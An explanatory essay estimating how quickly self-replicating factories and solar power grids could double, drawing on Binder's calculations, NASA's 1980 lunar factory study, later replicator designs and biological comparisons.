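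The payback time depends most on distance, rising from 1.7 days with no storage or long line to 28 days with storage and a 3,000 km line.

The best power converters use silicon carbide chips, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for a system designed to reproduce as fast as possible. Binder therefore uses ordinary silicon, which requires a magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy.

Some of the technology is unproven. Nobody makes such perovskite cells on a large scale, and researchers have tested the proposed battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours. The catalyst is a minor risk, because a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency only from about 55% to 50%.

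### Adding the factories

The payback time of 10.4 days leaves out the energy needed to build factories. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, has to run for 16 days before the energy that went into its metal equals the energy that went into the cell. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because the cell runs for years. In an economy growing at rate g, the average piece of equipment is only 1/g old, so each unit of output has to carry a larger share of the cost. Binder adds this up for 36 processes. With time in days, the result is

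payback time = 10.4 + 154 × g

At the fastest possible rate, g is 1 divided by this payback time, so 10.4g + 154g² = 1. The solution is g = 0.054 a day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building plants lengthen it to 16 days. Across versions with and without storage and the long line, the doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days. Even if materials were delayed 12 days at every link in the supply chain, it would stay within about a month.

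The AI model Claude supplied the plant sizes and build times. Most plants take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest take up to five. No comparable plant has ever been built that fast, and the quickest car factories take ten months. The conclusion depends less on these guesses than one might expect. When Binder instead used the capital needs of today's factories, without delays, the doubling time was 32 days. By Binder's formula, if every plant took a year to build, the doubling time would rise from 16 days to about seven weeks.

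As with other short-lived equipment, the film's short life would do little harm during rapid growth. If the grid doubled every 16 days, fewer than one panel in 2,000 would be more than six months old.

All these figures are upper limits on the growth of energy supply, and other industries could be slower. Binder thinks that mining and smelting probably would not slow growth much, but that vehicles, robots and chips might, because their supply chains are longer and their speed is much harder to estimate from physics. This uncertainty is a large gap in the argument. If energy were free but other industries kept their present methods, the economy would still take five and a half months to double, about ten times as long as the energy grid.

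### Materials for the grid

Binder also compares the amounts of elements in the grid with known reserves. The table gives these amounts in millions of tonnes. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, and panels on all the world's land could supply roughly 6,000 terawatts.

| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts | Needed for 1,000 terawatts | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 |
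| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 |

Iodine and cesium, both ingredients of the perovskite, run short first. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder expects that panels could be made without cesium. Tin runs short next. Binder says copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land, but that estimate includes undiscovered deposits. Present copper reserves would be enough for about 1,100 terawatts of panels, which would cover less than a fifth of the land.

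The rate of mining would limit growth much earlier. Each terawatt takes about 0.9 million tonnes of copper, and the world's mines produce about a million tonnes in 16 days. Once the grid reached roughly one terawatt, its next doubling would need nearly all the copper mined in that time. After that, new mines would have to open every few weeks, and even the quickest have taken most of a year to build.

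### NASA's factory on the Moon

Binder's grid is one part of a self-copying economy. A team at a 1980 NASA workshop tried to design a complete one. The workshop's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" that would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc-shaped factory 120 metres across. Under a roof of solar cells, robots would dig up soil, extract its elements, cast them into parts and use the parts to expand the factory.

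The NASA team chose a mass of 100 tons and a replication time of one year before designing the equipment. It then estimated that machinery able to produce 100 tons of its own components in a year would have a mass of 63 to 146 tons and use 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The chosen mass and replication time are therefore roughly consistent with each other, but the doubling time is still an assumption. NASA called the numbers crude estimates.

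Energy is not a strong reason to doubt the one-year figure. At the nominal 1.7 megawatts, the factory would have about 540 megajoules for each kilogram it added, seven times the energy Binder allows for making a kilogram of aluminium.

The year here is a working year, which the growth table counts as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. If each factory built only its own copy, output would reach 51,200 tons a year after ten working years. If all the factories worked together and each new machine started work immediately, output would grow 2.7-fold per working year and reach 1.2 million tons a year over the same period. This is the same continuous compounding as in the economy that made only steel and machines.

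### How much of itself could it make?

The team used "closure" to mean the share of its own needs that a factory can meet. *Feasibility*, one section of the study, calculates closure for raw materials. Processing 2 to 14 kg of lunar soil per kilogram of factory would supply more than 90% of the material. The rest is much harder to get because it consists of elements that are rare in the soil. A factory that needed only 18 elements would have to process 45 kg of soil per kilogram of factory to supply all its own raw materials, and one that used 84 elements, as American industry does, would have to process nearly 3,000 kg.

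The team suggested importing the last 5% to 10% from Earth, mostly as light items that are difficult to make, such as chips and ball bearings, which they called "vitamin parts". But if imports stay a fixed share of output, they grow with the factory. By the tenth working year, importing 5% of the slower version's output would mean about 2,600 tons a year, or 26 times the mass of the original seed. An automated sector on Earth would have the same problem if it bought its chips or precision mirrors from suppliers that grew slowly.

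It is less certain that the factory could make all its own parts than that it could produce all its own materials. An appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts, so its casting robot would have to shape a mould every 30 seconds. Proving that the factory could make every part would have required a complete parts list, which the team thought would take tens of thousands of hours to compile and analyse. Instead, they argued that most machines consist of common parts, such as screws, shafts and pipes, which a few processes can make.

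That argument is reasonable for a bulldozer but weak for electronics. The main study lists the chip plant's mass as 3 tons, and the appendix lists it as 7. Chips were far simpler in 1980, but a single modern EUV lithography machine weighs more than the whole seed.

### Designs since 1980

Freitas and Merkle (2004) report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the summer study took about 10,000 hours of work and that NASA's next leadership chose not to fund a follow-up. Freitas had been a member of the study team.

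Some later designs require less closure. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a spacecraft of under 100 kg that would mine asteroids and print its own mechanical parts. It could copy about 70% of its mass. It would carry spare chips, solar cells and lasers from Earth for its copies, so the number of copies would depend on how many spares it carried.

Shubov's *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) keeps people in charge and imports the most complicated machinery. Shubov notes that many industrial machines process their own weight in metal within days. For example, a 25-ton machine that makes steel pipe takes two days. The full set of machines needed to turn raw metal into finished parts would take 12 to 20 days. This is similar to Binder's doubling time, but it leaves out mining, smelting and power. It also measures only how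 much metal passes through a machine, and a machine that makes pipe can't make a copy of itself. Shubov says that nobody has built a self-replicating factory and that there is no way of knowing how long it would take.

### Bacteria, duckweed and rats

In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar use the doubling times of living things to estimate a limit on how fast robots could eventually double. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar give more weight to the animals because a machine that could rebuild an economy would need to control complicated behaviour, which bacteria can't do. They put the limit at days or weeks.

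Rats are a poor model for a factory, though, because they eat proteins and fats that other organisms have already made. A robot supplied with finished motors could also multiply quickly. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a better comparison because it grows from sunlight, air and dissolved minerals. It can double in one and a half to four days, so physics allows a solar-powered system to copy itself within days. But duckweed takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, while industry has to crush rock and smelt ore. Industry also needs materials that can carry electricity over long distances or support a bridge, which duckweed can't do.

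Davidson and Hadshar expect the last stage of an industrial explosion to be nanotechnology, meaning atomic-scale machines that can build almost any structure. Small machines have more surface area relative to their mass, so they can take in material faster. That advantage shrinks once they cover the ground, because they must share the same sunlight. Binder argues that nanotechnology would still need batteries and power lines if it used energy at night or far from where it collected it, and would then take weeks to double. If it used energy where and when it collected it, Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

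Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate from learning curves, which describe how costs fall as an industry gains experience. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. They start from a doubling time of one year and let the robot population grow a billionfold, to the number that 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power. The doubling time then falls to a few days in their cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the fastest.

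No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the method clearly fails at the fast end of its range. Even the middle case looks too fast for anything like an electrical grid. If Binder's system used the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, had no storage or long transmission lines and needed no factories, it would still take almost a day to double, partly because new solar panels can't generate power at night. Davidson and Hadshar add that another kind of equipment with a slower learning curve could limit the growth of robots.

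### What a demonstration would require

Energy alone is therefore a weak reason to think that doubling in weeks is impossible. But these calculations are far from a working design, and they can't be used to predict when engineers might have one. *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the closing section of NASA's study, says that even the final design of the lunar factory would have to wait for experiments.

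The team proposed four steps. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to assemble another. In the second, the robot would also make other useful products. In the third, it would receive only metal bars and sheets, so it would also have to build the machines that make its parts. In the fourth, it would start from soil and ore.

Borgue and Hein note that engineers have built simple machines that assemble copies of themselves from ready-made parts. This is only the first step toward machines that can reproduce from raw materials. The human economy as a whole is the only system known to make all its own machines from raw materials, and nobody knows how much smaller a self-sufficient version could be.
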